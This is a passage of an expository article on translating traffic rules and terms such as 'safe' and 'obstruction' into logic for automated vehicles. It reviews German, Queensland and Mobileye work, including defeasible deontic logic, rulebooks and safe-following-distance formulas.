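The sufficient version must never be true when the necessary version is false. If a programmer forgot the convoy clause in the sufficient version and included only the speed, the monitor would report that the drivers of the convoy in the last row had both kept and broken the rule. Software can find this kind of mistake before any test drive because it is a contradiction between two definitions.

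It can't detect a definition that is consistent but legally wrong. Read literally, the convoy clause exempts any pair of vehicles if at least one belongs to a convoy. A private car tailgating the last lorry of a convoy would then count as obeying the rule. Westhofen and colleagues call their convoy condition partial, and it is easily fixed by exempting a pair only if both vehicles belong to the convoy. But a lawyer could easily miss the mistake, because "vehicles in a convoy are exempt" sounds right.

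"Enough distance" can also have two versions. Suppose that at a certain speed, 70 metres is enough even on a wet road, and 40 metres is too little even on a dry one. The monitor can then report "satisfied" at 70 metres or more and, if the rule certainly applies, "violated" below 40. Between those distances, the verdict depends on how wet the road is and remains undecided until the car detects this.

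### "Obstruction" and "safe" in the same form

The German project did not cover the Australian rule on crossing the dividing line, but its method can be applied to that rule. To confirm that a car was avoiding an obstruction when it crossed, a monitor needs a sufficient condition for "obstruction". One candidate is that the vehicle ahead has stood for at least a minute with its hazard lights on and nobody in the driver's seat, with no queue or red light in front of it. To report that there was no obstruction, the monitor needs a necessary condition that was not met. This condition could be that the object ahead leaves too little room to pass on the car's own side of the line. A van that stopped ten seconds ago, with its driver still at the wheel, may meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, in which case the monitor reports "undecided".

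The tow truck is a counterexample to this condition as well as to the simpler rule about hazard lights, so the condition is sufficient only in the cases that the author foresaw. The minute's wait and the empty seat are also only evidence that the driver has parked. Breaking the term into parts still leaves a guess here, which somebody has to check against real vans.

Some recent work approaches "safe" by breaking down the related notion of risk. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (2026) describes a driving system that uses the results of perception to fill an ontology of driving risks. It then applies if-then rules to derive events in the scene and risk relations between the things in it. The system reads the basic conditions from structured data or computes them from measured states and how they change. Some risks depend on only a few motion conditions, while others combine several road users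 and their relations over time. The man with the boxes would be the more complicated kind, because the danger depends on the van that hides him, his path and the car's speed. Such rules can establish that a risk is present, but they don't define how much risk counts as "unsafe".

### How far the highway project got

Westhofen and colleagues (*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, 2022) found over 160 rules relevant to highway driving and formalised 111 of them, or 69 per cent. Another 26 per cent define terms, which the two layers already cover, and 4 per cent are explanations. The few that remain set priorities between rules.

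The rules required more than 600 terms, half of them observables and half atoms. Fewer than 60 of the atoms (at most a fifth) could not be completely formalised, and about half of those were vague legal concepts. But a rule is complete only if all its atoms are, so just 62 per cent of the formalised rules (about 69) were complete.

Vague legal concepts thus made up only about a tenth of the atoms. This is encouraging, but the count gives a minor term the same weight as "endanger", which is one of the project's examples of vagueness and is closely tied to the meaning of "unsafe". The count also comes from highways, where traffic is more uniform than in a street with shops and delivery vans.

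"Complete" also means only that the engineers had traced a rule down to observables, and about 300 terms counted as observables only because the project assumed that a perception system could recognise them. Nobody tested that assumption on a real car. The engineers created simulated scenarios for 26 rules and used hand-built monitors to check both that drivers had kept each rule and that they had broken it. These tests are a reasonable check on the programming, but they don't measure how often the monitors' results would match lawyers' judgments about unfamiliar traffic, or how much ordinary driving would come out as "undecided".

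Later work from the same research group is about searching records of driving. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2024), in *Answering Temporal Conjunctive Queries over Description Logic Ontologies for Situation Recognition*, point out that recognising a dangerous situation in test data requires domain knowledge and a way to express time. They combine an ontology with queries about how things change. An engineer could use such a query to look for a vehicle that stands still while another crosses the line to pass it, without naming the vehicles in advance. Westhofen, Jung and Neider (2025), in *Temporal Conjunctive Query Answering via Rewriting*, developed a method for answering these queries and proposed a restricted form that tends to perform well. However, *A Qualitative Analysis of the German Road Traffic Regulations (StVO)* (2025) observes that existing attempts to formalise the law typically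 cover only a limited part of it.

### Agreement between the lawyer and the car

A rule can be complete and still mean something different to the car than to a lawyer. Westhofen and colleagues use the word congruence for agreement between the cases a lawyer would put under a term and the cases the system puts under it. They start from an old model of meaning with three elements: a word, the concept that somebody connects with it, and the things in the world that fall under the concept. In their notation, *C*(*s*) is the set of things that a person or system puts under the word *s*. A lawyer with the function *C*₁ and a car with the function *C*₂ are congruent if

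*C*₁(*s*) = *C*₂(*s*) for every word *s* that both use.

They don't expect the monitor to match a lawyer's judgment on traffic rules perfectly. Their practical goal is that whenever the monitor classifies a drive as lawful, a lawyer would agree. This goal is sensible for safety, but a useless monitor that never classified any drive as lawful would also meet it. A developer therefore also needs to know how many lawful drives the monitor fails to confirm.

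Decomposition is also supposed to help with congruence. If the lawyer and the engineer agree on a set of basic words and on how to define other words from them, they will also agree on the defined words. This assumes that the context is clear and the grammar unambiguous. Westhofen and colleagues think lawmakers intentionally write traffic rules this way. Decomposition works well for "the distance to the preceding vehicle" but less well for "safe", whose meaning depends partly on context, as when it describes a child, a beach or a shovel.

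It is also hard to get everyone to agree on what the basic words mean. The lawyer's wording passes through requirements engineers, designers, programmers and testers, often at different companies, and each may understand even a simple word such as "vehicle" differently. The lawyer may take it for granted that a tram is a vehicle, while a machine-learning engineer trains the perception software on data without any rail vehicles. The car may then apply the distance rule correctly to everything it classes as a vehicle and still drive too close to a tram.

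Somebody also has to justify the decision to stop decomposing. The project treated "vehicle" as observable based on an explanation in ordinary language. Under a stricter approach, the project would ask the lawyers to define the words in that explanation, such as "machine" and "transportation", and this could go on for a long time. For the delivery van, the empty driver's seat may not be observable. A camera may capture it well at noon and not at all through tinted glass at night, so whether it counts as observable depends on which sensors the carmaker buys and where the car drives.

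Vagueness causes trouble before development begins. If lawyers can explain a term such as "generally" only with examples, engineers have to guess what else it covers. Even a sharply defined term leaves three kinds of uncertainty, which the project illustrates with stopping on a wet road. If the engineers forgot about weather when they defined stopping distance, the uncertainty is ontological, because something relevant is missing from the car's description of the world. If the definition includes weather but the rain sensor is unreliable, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning there is a fact the car doesn't know. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. For example, the car may be able to estimate only a probability distribution for the grip between tyre and road, and so only a probability that the gap ahead is long enough to stop in.

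A better rain sensor reduces the epistemic uncertainty, and a longer gap allows for chance. Neither reliably compensates for a forgotten factor, because the car has no sign that anything is missing. The qualification problem therefore also arises when defining a measurable quantity.

Developers can at least make such mistakes easier to trace by recording which definition of a term they used to label the training data. In the tram example, if a tester notices that the car keeps too little distance from rail vehicles, somebody can check the recorded definition of "vehicle", find the mismatch and settle it with the lawyer. Westhofen and colleagues found it almost impossible to keep track of so many rules and terms without such records. They left the tools for tracking them to future work.

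### Recording the assumptions

Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) aim mainly for traceability in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*. They criticise direct translations of traffic law into logic, including the German highway project, for hiding assumptions in the formulas. The 10 m/s in the sufficient version of "generally" is the kind of assumption they mean, because a reader of the formula can't tell who chose the figure or for what kind of traffic.

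In their method, developers first analyse a traffic scene the way German lawyers analyse a case. They pose a question, set out the relevant law and its conditions, apply these to the scene and state the result, writing down each assumption they make. They then enter the analysis into two ontologies linked by if-then rules. One describes the road and everything on it, and the other connects legal sources and facts with the manoeuvres open to the car.

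Salem and colleagues tried this on Section 26 of the German regulations, which gives right of way to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use a pedestrian crossing. No sensor observes an intention, so they built up to it in steps:

1. If the crossing's road markings are in a certain zone ahead of the car, the car has detected them.
2. If the car has detected both the markings and the blue crossing sign, and is near the crossing, there is a valid crossing.
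3. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
4. If a pedestrian intends to cross, the car should stop.

In one scene, a pedestrian walks straight onto the crossing, and the rules make the car stop. In another, the pedestrian crosses the road between the approaching car and the crossing, a little way from the markings. He is outside the zone that counts as "near" the crossing, so the rules don't classify him as intending to cross. The car continues at its desired speed and hits him.

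The logic was consistent, so a consistency check could not have revealed the fault. The developers found it by comparing the result with what the car should have done. They then traced it to the recorded assumption that a position near the crossing signals an intention to cross, and removed the requirement for an exact location. Some German court decisions support the change, because they allowed pedestrians to cross without using the markings. But the car now stops for everyone standing on the pavement near a crossing, including people who are only talking or waiting for a bus. Salem and colleagues suggest adding facts such as the pedestrian's posture.

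The difference between necessary and sufficient conditions helps explain both results. Standing right beside a crossing is fairly good evidence that someone intends to cross, so the original rule used something like a sufficient condition. But the distance rule shows that to be sure of fulfilling a duty, the car has to act whenever the duty might apply, so it needs a necessary condition. The repaired rule comes closer to one but causes unnecessary stops. Adding posture could reduce these stops if cameras can read it reliably, but it would be one more observable to justify.

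The demonstration covered one section of the regulations and two scenes, and the developers entered each scene by hand. It is unclear whether the method would remain practical for a whole traffic code. The highway project covered far more law but recorded less of its reasoning. A carmaker would need both the broad coverage and the detailed record of reasoning.

Salem and colleagues also raise a legal objection that better records don't remove. They report that in German jurisprudence the formalisation of law is "not generally deemed permissible". Undefined legal terms keep the law flexible and allow it to develop, and the accepted methods of interpretation can't always give them a precise meaning. Salem and colleagues therefore don't claim that a car following their specification is acting lawfully. In the highway project, likewise, "satisfied" means only that the driving agrees with one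 law firm's reading of the rules. If a court rejected that reading, the developers would have to find every formula that relies on it.

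## Writing down exceptions and priorities between rules

Words such as "safe" and "obstruction" usually appear inside rules, and many traffic rules have exceptions. Rule 140 of the Queensland road rules forbids drivers to overtake unless they have a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. A program built from plain if-then rules handles "unless" badly because it can't withdraw a conclusion when new facts are added.

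### Why "unless" breaks a plain rule

Suppose a programmer writes rule 140 as two plain statements: no driver may overtake, and a driver may overtake if he has a clear view and can do it safely. On an open road both statements apply and contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the program could derive that the car may drive along the pavement.

The programmer could instead merge the statements into one rule that the driver must not overtake if he lacks a clear view or cannot overtake safely. That removes the contradiction, but the program now has to establish that the view is blocked before it can forbid overtaking. If a camera is dirty and the program can't determine how much of the road is visible, the merged rule does not forbid overtaking.

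Merging a rule and its exceptions into one condition also gets harder as exceptions accumulate. Under section 200 of the Queensland Government's *Transport Operations (Road Use Management—Road Rules) Regulation 2009* (2009), the driver of a truck at least 7.5 metres long must not stop on a road in a built-up area for more than an hour. The driver may stop for longer if a sign allows it or if the driver is loading or unloading the whole time. These rules apply "unless a local law otherwise provides". A programmer who combined them all into one condition would have to edit it whenever a council made such a law.

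### Rules that other rules can override

Defeasible deontic logic keeps a general rule separate from its exceptions and records which prevails. "Defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides it, and "deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, used this logic to check a simulated self-driving car against the state's overtaking rules. In their paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, they explain its parts with examples about motorbikes and "edge filtering", which means riding past slow traffic along the edge of the road:

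- *Facts* are statements that the program takes as certain, such as that this vehicle is a motorbike.
- *Strict rules*, written →, have no exceptions. A motorbike is a vehicle.
- *Defeasible rules*, written ⇒, hold unless something overrides them. A motorbike may edge filter.
- *Defeaters*, written ⇝, block a conclusion without proving its opposite. If the rider lacks the right licence, the program can no longer conclude that he may edge filter.
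- *A priority relation*, written ≫, states which of two conflicting rules is stronger.

Leaving strict rules aside, a program may draw a conclusion if at least one rule supporting it applies and every applicable rule against it is weaker than some applicable rule supporting it. If two conflicting rules apply and neither has priority, the program concludes nothing on that point, so it avoids the contradiction from which, in classical logic, every statement would follow.

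Priorities are easy to get backwards. In one example, vehicles in general may not edge filter, but motorbikes may, and the motorbike rule has priority. A motorbike should therefore be allowed to edge filter, but the paper gives the opposite result, apparently by mistake.

The deontic part adds three operators. [O] marks an obligation, [F] a prohibition and [P] a permission. They are linked by definition:

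[F] overtake ≡ [O] ¬overtake

[P] overtake ≡ ¬[O] ¬overtake

A prohibition on overtaking is an obligation not to overtake, and permission to overtake is the absence of that obligation. The same act can't be both forbidden and permitted, so when one rule forbids overtaking and another permits it, the program needs a priority between the rules to decide which one applies.

### Encoding the Queensland overtaking rules

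The project encoded each rule by hand in four steps:

1. Define the atoms in the rule.
2. Identify the kind of norm. "Must not" signals a prohibition, while "means" signals a definition.
3. Arrange the atoms and norms into an if-then structure.
4. Write the result in defeasible deontic logic, with priorities.

The atoms' names follow five patterns, such as subject-predicate-object, to make encodings more consistent. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which several people encoded the same law in very different ways, but agreed much more once they shared a naming convention.

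For rule 140 the result is short. With simplified names, it reads:

- r140: ⇒ [F] overtake
- r140exc: clear view of approaching traffic ∧ can safely overtake ⇒ [P] overtake
- r140exc ≫ r140

The first rule has nothing to the left of its arrow, so it always applies. If the car establishes both a clear view and a safe pass, the exception also applies and overrides the prohibition. If it can't establish either one, the prohibition stands. The dirty camera now keeps the prohibition in place, as a cautious engineer would want.

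This caution depends on whether the general rule is a prohibition or a permission. The encoding of Rule 142, on overtaking to the right of a vehicle, starts from a permission and treats prohibitions as exceptions, for instance when the vehicle ahead is turning right. If the car's cameras miss the indicator, the exception isn't triggered and the car is still permitted to overtake. The same missing fact can therefore make the car wait under one rule and go under another. Whoever encodes the rules has to check, for each exception, whether a missing fact leads to the safer result, and if not, require positive evidence that the exception does not apply.

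Rule 141 is a better test of the method because it has more exceptions. Australians drive on the left and normally overtake on the right, and this rule restricts overtaking on the left. The table compares the statute with the encoding printed in the workshop paper.

| Part of rule 141 | Statute | Encoding as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | No overtaking to the left of a vehicle | Same |
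| Bicycle riders | Exempt | Permission, with priority |
| (a) | On a multi-lane road, if the vehicle can be safely overtaken in a marked lane to its left | Same conditions, with priority |
| (b) | If the vehicle is signalling right for a right turn, or for a U-turn from the centre of the road, and overtaking on its left is safe | Two rules with the same conditions, each with priority |
| (c) | If the vehicle is stationary and can be safely overtaken to its left | Stationary, and can be safely overtaken in a marked lane, with priority |
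| (d), first part | If the driver is lawfully lane filtering | Permission, with priority |
| (d), second part | If the driver is lawfully edge filtering | Permission, with no priority shown |

Clause (c) of the statute doesn't mention a marked lane, but the encoding seems to reuse an atom from clause (a). As a result, the encoding prohibits some maneuvers that the statute allows and allows some that the statute prohibits. Suppose a car has broken down near the middle of a wide street without lane markings, with plenty of room on its left. The statute allows a driver to pass on the left, but the encoding doesn't because there is no marked lane.

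Suppose a vehicle is standing in the left lane of a marked road, and the only safe lane for passing it is to its right. The atom is true, because the vehicle can be safely overtaken in a marked lane. In the encoding, clause (a) has a further atom requiring the lane to be on the left, but clause (c) does not. The rule as printed would therefore permit passing on the left because there is a safe gap on the right. A simple repair is to add to clause (c) the atom that clause (b) already uses for whether it is safe to overtake to the left.

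The program reaches no result when a motorcyclist edge filters lawfully. The general prohibition and the permission in clause (d) both apply, and because the rules set no priority between them, the program derives neither. The project classed a manoeuvre as legal if the program permitted it at every moment, and as illegal if the program prohibited it at any moment, so a moment with no result meets neither condition. The listing is a figure and may have lost its last line in printing, in which case the rules the team ran could be correct.

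Software could find the missing priority by listing every pair of conflicting rules without one. It could not find the error in clause (c), because the clause creates no inconsistency, so someone has to compare the encoding with the statute clause by clause. Bhuiyan and colleagues point out that only courts can interpret Australian law authoritatively, so no official answer exists against which to check an encoding. That matters for "safely", but a reader can still check whether a clause contains the words "marked lane" without a court's interpretation.

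Encoders also have to connect rules to each other. Even when rule 141 permits overtaking on the left, rule 140 still requires a clear view and a safe pass. If the program treats "overtake" and "overtake to the left" as unrelated atoms, a prohibition on the first won't apply to the second.

### Where the program decides what is "safe"

In rule 140, "can safely overtake" is a single atom. The logic determines what follows if the atom is true, but not whether it is true. In *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (2023), Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues decided this with handwritten database queries, of which they wrote 694 for the overtaking rules. The database is a pair of ontologies that describe the car's behaviour and its surroundings.

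Some atoms need only a simple lookup. Others need a formula, and the formula then becomes the working definition of the legal term. For "the vehicle is on the centre of the road", the query finds the total number of lanes, *N*, and the number of the lane that the vehicle is in, *n*. The atom is true if

*n* ≥ ⌊*N*/*n*⌋ and *n* < *N*,

where the brackets mean rounding down. On a three-lane road, this picks out the middle lane, as it should. On a two-lane road it is never true. Lane 1 fails the first condition, because 1 is less than 2, and lane 2 fails the second. A driver waiting beside the centre line to make a U-turn on an ordinary two-lane street would therefore never count as being on the centre of the road, and the U-turn exception in rule 141 could never apply to the car behind him. The encoding of the exception is correct, but the query cancels it.

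For "the vehicle can be safely overtaken in a marked lane", the program queries whether the car is at a safe distance and whether it can safely change lanes. It answers both with published methods for calculating distances, so the meaning of "safely" comes from a formula outside the logic. This is sensible, since a logic of permissions is poorly suited to calculating braking distances. Bhuiyan and colleagues say that their logic handles vague terms, but how well those terms are handled depends mostly on these queries.

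The simulator supplies data every 0.05 seconds, so the program applies these thresholds many times in one manoeuvre. One example lasted 11.1 seconds, or 222 time steps. The program found a single violation, at 5.9 seconds, when the car did not keep a safe distance from an approaching vehicle, and classed the whole manoeuvre as illegal. This is strict but workable in a simulator, where positions are exact, but on a real road one noisy measurement could cause the program to class a whole manoeuvre as illegal.

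### Comparing the program with drivers

To test their system, Bhuiyan and colleagues created 40 overtaking manoeuvres in a driving simulator. Each of eight scenarios had five manoeuvres, two clearly legal or illegal and three borderline. Thirty-two licensed drivers, including eight driving trainers, watched videos of the manoeuvres. Each trainer judged 20 and each of the other drivers judged ten, which gave 400 judgements, ten for every manoeuvre. The participants saw each video twice, with three angles on one screen, and wrote down a reason if they thought the manoeuvre was illegal.

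The participants agreed with the program about legality 84 per cent of the time in the clear cases and 59 per cent of the time in the borderline ones. The raw counts are close to these averages, with 27 disagreements in 160 clear judgements and 95 in 240 borderline ones. Agreement about the reason for illegality was similar, at 86 per cent in the clear cases and 59 per cent in the borderline ones.

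The result for clear cases is some evidence that the encoding gives sensible answers when the facts are obvious. Perfect agreement was unlikely, because drivers make mistakes about the law. Some participants, including trainers, called a manoeuvre illegal because it involved overtaking on the left, although rule 141 allows that in several situations. But these cases barely test the threshold for "safe". If the program calculated a safe distance of 10 metres, a clear case might have a gap of 1 metre or 20 metres. A program with a threshold of 5 or 15 metres would have given the same answers.

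The 59 per cent is harder to interpret. Bhuiyan and colleagues expected a figure near 50, reasoning that people can't reliably judge borderline cases, and they take the result as a sign that the cases were borderline. However, they chose those cases by their own threshold. If the calculated safe distance is 10 metres, a borderline gap would be 9 or 11 metres, which people may not find hard to judge.

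Suppose every participant thought 20 metres was the minimum safe gap. They would all confidently call both 9 and 11 metres unsafe. Their answers would match the program's at 9 metres but not at 11, so with equal numbers of each gap, agreement would be exactly 50 per cent. A figure near 50 can therefore mean that people are unsure near the program's threshold, or that they are sure and the threshold is in the wrong place.

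A better comparison than guessing may be always answering "illegal" to the borderline videos. The program seems to have classed 25 of the 40 manoeuvres as illegal. If each scenario contained one clearly legal and one clearly illegal manoeuvre, the program classed 17 of the 24 borderline ones as illegal. Someone who always answered "illegal" would have agreed with it on 71 per cent of those, more often than the participants did.

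The borderline result gives little support for the program's definition of "safe", but doesn't refute it. A more informative test would vary the gap widely to find the distance at which people's answers change.

### Encoding the permission to go round an obstruction

The same logic can express the rule that matters to the car behind the delivery van. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Overtaking lanes factsheet* (2017) gives the general rule that a driver may not cross a continuous centre line to overtake, except to pass a bicycle rider. Rule 139 of the model rules from the Parliamentary Counsel's Committee lets a driver cross to avoid an obstruction. *When can you cross unbroken lines*, a guide from the Australian motoring organisation NRMA, gives a fallen tree, a crashed vehicle and a broken-down car as examples of obstructions. A slower vehicle, or one stopped in a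 line of traffic, is not an obstruction.

A simplified encoding needs rules for the word and rules for the manoeuvre. The rules for "obstruction", as applied to vehicles, could be:

- d1: blocks the lane ⇒ obstruction
- d2: stopped in traffic, or only slow ⇝ ¬obstruction
- d3: broken down or crashed ⇒ obstruction
- d3 ≫ d2

The rules for crossing the line could be:

- p1: solid line ⇒ [F] cross
- p2: obstruction ∧ clear view ∧ necessary and reasonable ∧ safe ⇒ [P] cross
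- p3: police officer signals stop ⇒ [F] cross
- p2 ≫ p1 and p3 ≫ p2

Rule d2 is a defeater rather than a rule for the opposite conclusion because the legal definition contains the words "only because." If the same vehicle has also broken down, d3 overrides d2.

The table shows the results for five scenes on a road with a solid line. Unless stated otherwise, the car has a clear view and crossing would be safe, necessary and reasonable.

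| Scene | Rules that apply | May the car cross? |
|---|---|---|
| Van whose driver is in a shop | d1, p1, p2 | Yes |
| Queue at a red light | d1, d2, p1 | No |
| Car that stopped in traffic and then broke down | d1, d2, d3, p1, p2 | Yes |
| Van just before a blind bend | d1, p1 | No |
| Van, with an officer signalling the car to stop | d1, p1, p2, p3 | No |

The programmer can add the exception for cyclists by writing one more permission, with priority above p1 and below p3. No existing rule has to change, which is the main practical advantage of separate rules over one long condition.

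The encoding still has a dangerous default. Suppose the van is the last vehicle in a queue and hides the others from the car's cameras. The car can't establish that the van has stopped in traffic, so d2 doesn't apply, and the program classifies the van as an obstruction under d1. The other conditions in p2 may still stop the car from crossing, but the program shouldn't rely on them to compensate for misclassifying the van.

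One solution is to replace d1 with the sufficient condition suggested earlier for a monitor, which requires a minute's wait, hazard lights, an empty driver's seat and a clear road ahead of the van. The car would then stay in its lane if any of this information were missing. But it would also wait behind a genuine obstruction whenever a driver forgot his hazard lights.

The encoding leaves an even larger gap with "necessary and reasonable", which it treats as a single atom. The driver has to consider how long the van is likely to stay and how dangerous it is to cross a solid line there. Defeasible logic can record that one rule overrides another, but it doesn't weigh a longer wait against a slightly greater risk.

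### A truck, a solid line and a nervous car

Morignot and Nashashibi (2012) worked on almost the same scene ten years before the Queensland papers, in *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance*. A truck has stopped to unload furniture, and the lane behind it has a continuous line on one side and a pavement on the other. They drew on the driving experience of people in their laboratory to build an ontology of vehicles, roads and traffic regulation, and added if-then rules to choose the car's next move.

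In their rule for this scene, the car moves into the other lane if all of the following hold:

- It has stopped behind another vehicle in the same lane.
- A line that it can physically cross separates the two lanes.
- Moving into the other lane is illegal.
- The other lane is clear.
- The car's "driver emotion" is "nervous".

The emotion indicates whether the car has waited long enough ("nervous") or should keep waiting ("relaxed"). Morignot and Nashashibi treated the length of the wait as a question for psychology, and another program would have to switch the car from one state to the other.

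The rule doesn't use the concept of an obstruction, so it applies to any vehicle stopped in front, whatever the reason. A car at the back of a queue for a red light would pull out after waiting long enough if the oncoming lane was clear. A companion rule sends the car onto the pavement if that is the only way past, and as printed it doesn't require the pavement to be clear of people. These rules were early demonstrations on two scenes and shouldn't be judged as a design for a real car. They do show that a car can't rely on waiting time alone and must also determine why the vehicle ahead has stopped.

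The rule language used plain if-then logic, which could add conclusions but never withdraw them. To work around this, the system reasoned about one step at a time and updated the facts between steps. The language also couldn't define a clear lane as one with no vehicle in it, so somebody had to list the clear lanes and the illegal moves by hand.

In the Australian encoding, crossing the line is lawful when the exception applies. Morignot and Nashashibi treated the same manoeuvre as a breach of French traffic law that a police officer would probably excuse. The two cars might drive identically, but their developers would need different justifications. An encoder can check an exception against the legal text, but for a tolerated breach someone has to judge which laws a car may break, and in Morignot and Nashashibi's system the laboratory's drivers did this.

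### Ranking outcomes with a rulebook

Sometimes the car has no option that satisfies every rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy for choosing among imperfect options. A rulebook is a set of rules, some ranked above others. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome at zero or more, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the number of seconds the car spends above it. For a collision with a person, it could be the energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision still brakes as hard as possible.

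The ranking of rules produces a ranking of outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *y* violates more than *x* does. With a complete ranking, the better outcome is the one that violates the most important rule less. If the two outcomes tie on that rule, the next rule on the list decides, and so on.

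One of their examples has an obstacle in the car's lane and four possible paths. Path *a* ends at the obstacle, *b* squeezes past it within the lane, and *c* and *d* cross the lane boundary to give it more room. Four rules score the paths, with 1 for a violation:

| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't get blocked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep enough clearance from the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
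| Stay in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the path short | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |

Suppose the rule against getting blocked ranks highest and path length ranks lowest, while nobody has ranked clearance against lane keeping. Path *a* is the worst, because each of the others does better on the top rule. Path *c* beats *d* because it is shorter and otherwise equal. But *b* and *c* can't be ranked against each other, because *b* does better on lane keeping and *c* does better on clearance.

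A developer can settle this by ranking the two middle rules. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car squeezes past. The reverse ranking gives *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car crosses the line. When a man is stepping out from behind the delivery van, most people would probably want clearance ranked higher.

The rulebook still needs a definition of "obstruction". If the obstacle were the last car in a queue, the self-driving car should stop and wait, so path *a* would be correct, but the ranking above puts it last. To prevent this, a developer would have to define "blocked" so that it excludes queues, or add a higher-ranked rule against driving round them. Either way, the developer would again have to answer the questions behind d1 and d2.

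Strict ranking also means that no improvement on a lower rule can justify even a tiny violation of a higher one. If clearance ranked above path length and more clearance always scored better, the car would take absurdly wide detours. Censi and colleagues avoid this in the example with a threshold. Once the car is far enough from the obstacle, the score is zero and extra distance doesn't improve it. They suggest that developers could learn such thresholds from local driving data while keeping the safety rules at the top of the ranking.

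They also prove that developers can refine a rulebook in certain ways without reversing any existing strict preference, such as by ranking two previously unranked rules or adding a new rule below all the others. This suits a company that starts with an international rulebook and adds local details. But legal exceptions often have to rank near the top. The rule to obey a police officer's signal, for example, can reverse earlier preferences when added there, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

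A developer could use an encoding in defeasible logic to calculate the score for one rule in a rulebook. The encoding would determine whether crossing the line was lawful, and the rulebook's ranking of its rules would determine what the car should do if every available path broke at least one of them.

### Adding time and space

The rules for the van barely cover timing, although the car may have to wait before it can cross and must return to its lane afterwards. *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic* (Chan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds time intervals to defeasible deontic logic and applies the result to the UK Highway Code. An interval can have a start but no known end, which suits an unloading van because the time it stopped may be known but not the time it will leave. The logic also separates the person responsible for an event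 from the person who carries it out, which is useful for rules about passengers' behaviour.

Temporal logic can express words such as "before" and "until". A driver at a stop sign, for example, must remain stopped until there is a safe gap, and the gap must last until he enters the junction. Here "safe gap" is again a single atom. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) uses a logic that can also describe the space a car occupies, the space it intends to enter and the free space in front of it. The paper represents a pedestrian who wants to cross as a fixed object that reserves the full width of the road, because its model has no pavements.

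With such a logic, an engineer can define a "safe gap" as a free stretch of road with at least a minimum length. The logic can compare the two lengths, but the engineer still has to calculate the minimum from the vehicles' speeds and how hard they can brake.

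## Calculating a safe distance

In the logics just described, a "safe gap" is a single atom, so the engineer has to supply its minimum length. Researchers have formalised this part of "safe" more fully than any other, at least for one car following another. The calculation uses only school physics, but the answer depends largely on several assumptions about how the drivers will behave.

### The following-distance formula

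The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* bases RSS on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others on every side, cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, so RSS aims for a car that never causes an accident and that allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

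They doubted that test driving could show that a car was safe enough. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a car would have to drive some 30 million miles to show that it was as safe as a human driver, and 30 billion to show that it was a thousand times safer. Developers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. A mathematical proof avoids the need for this driving, but it covers only the car's decisions, so developers still have to test the sensors separately.

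Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. The car in front suddenly brakes, and the follower takes a moment to react. The gap was safe if the follower can still stop without touching the car in front. The calculation needs six quantities:

- *v* and *u*, the speeds of the follower and the car in front
- *ρ*, the follower's response time
- *a*, the most that the follower might accelerate during the response
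- *b*, the least that the follower will brake afterwards
- *B*, the hardest that the car in front will brake

During the response, the follower covers a distance of *vρ*, plus another ½*aρ*² if it is accelerating. By then its speed is *v* + *aρ*. A car that brakes steadily at a rate *b* from a speed *s* takes *s*/*b* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *s*/2, so it covers *s*²/(2*b*). The car in front also covers some distance before it stops, *u*²/(2*B*), and the follower can use that stretch of road too. The minimum safe gap is therefore

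*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

or zero if this comes out negative.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so the proof also has to rule out a collision before they stop. It does this by assuming that the follower brakes less hard than the car in front. Once the two speeds are equal, the car in front is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

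### Different assumptions, different distances

Take two cars travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. The follower responds in 1 second and may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the follower is sure to brake at only 4 m/s², the minimum gap is

30 + 1 + 32²/8 − 30²/16 = 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres.

If the follower is sure to brake at 8 m/s², the third term falls from 128 to 64 and the gap falls to 38.75 metres. The table shows the effect of changing one other assumption.

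| Assumption | Gap if the follower brakes at 4 m/s² | Gap if it brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 103 m | 39 m |
| Response takes half a second | 79 m | 19 m |
| No acceleration during the response | 86 m | 30 m |
| Car in front can brake at 10 m/s² | 114 m | 50 m |
| Car in front can stop dead | 159 m | 95 m |

Human drivers use simpler rules. One is to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which at this speed means 60 metres. A German rule of thumb is to keep a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h, which gives 54 metres. The formula gives these distances if the follower brakes at about 6.0 and 6.5 m/s² respectively, with the other assumptions unchanged.

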